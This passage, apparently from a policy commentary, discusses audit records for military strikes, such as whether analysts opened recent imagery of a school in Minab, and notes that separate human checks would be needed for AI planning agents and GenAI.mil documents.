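With a complete record, inspectors could have seen whether anyone opened a recent image of the school in Minab before the strike, and the requirement itself might have led someone to look for one. The record would not prove that the analyst paid attention, since someone can open an image and barely look at it.

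The draft covers only strikes. Planning agents would need a separate promise saying who checks a simulation's assumptions before a commander sees its results. For most documents people write with GenAI.mil, a recorded check by a second person would take more effort than it is worth.
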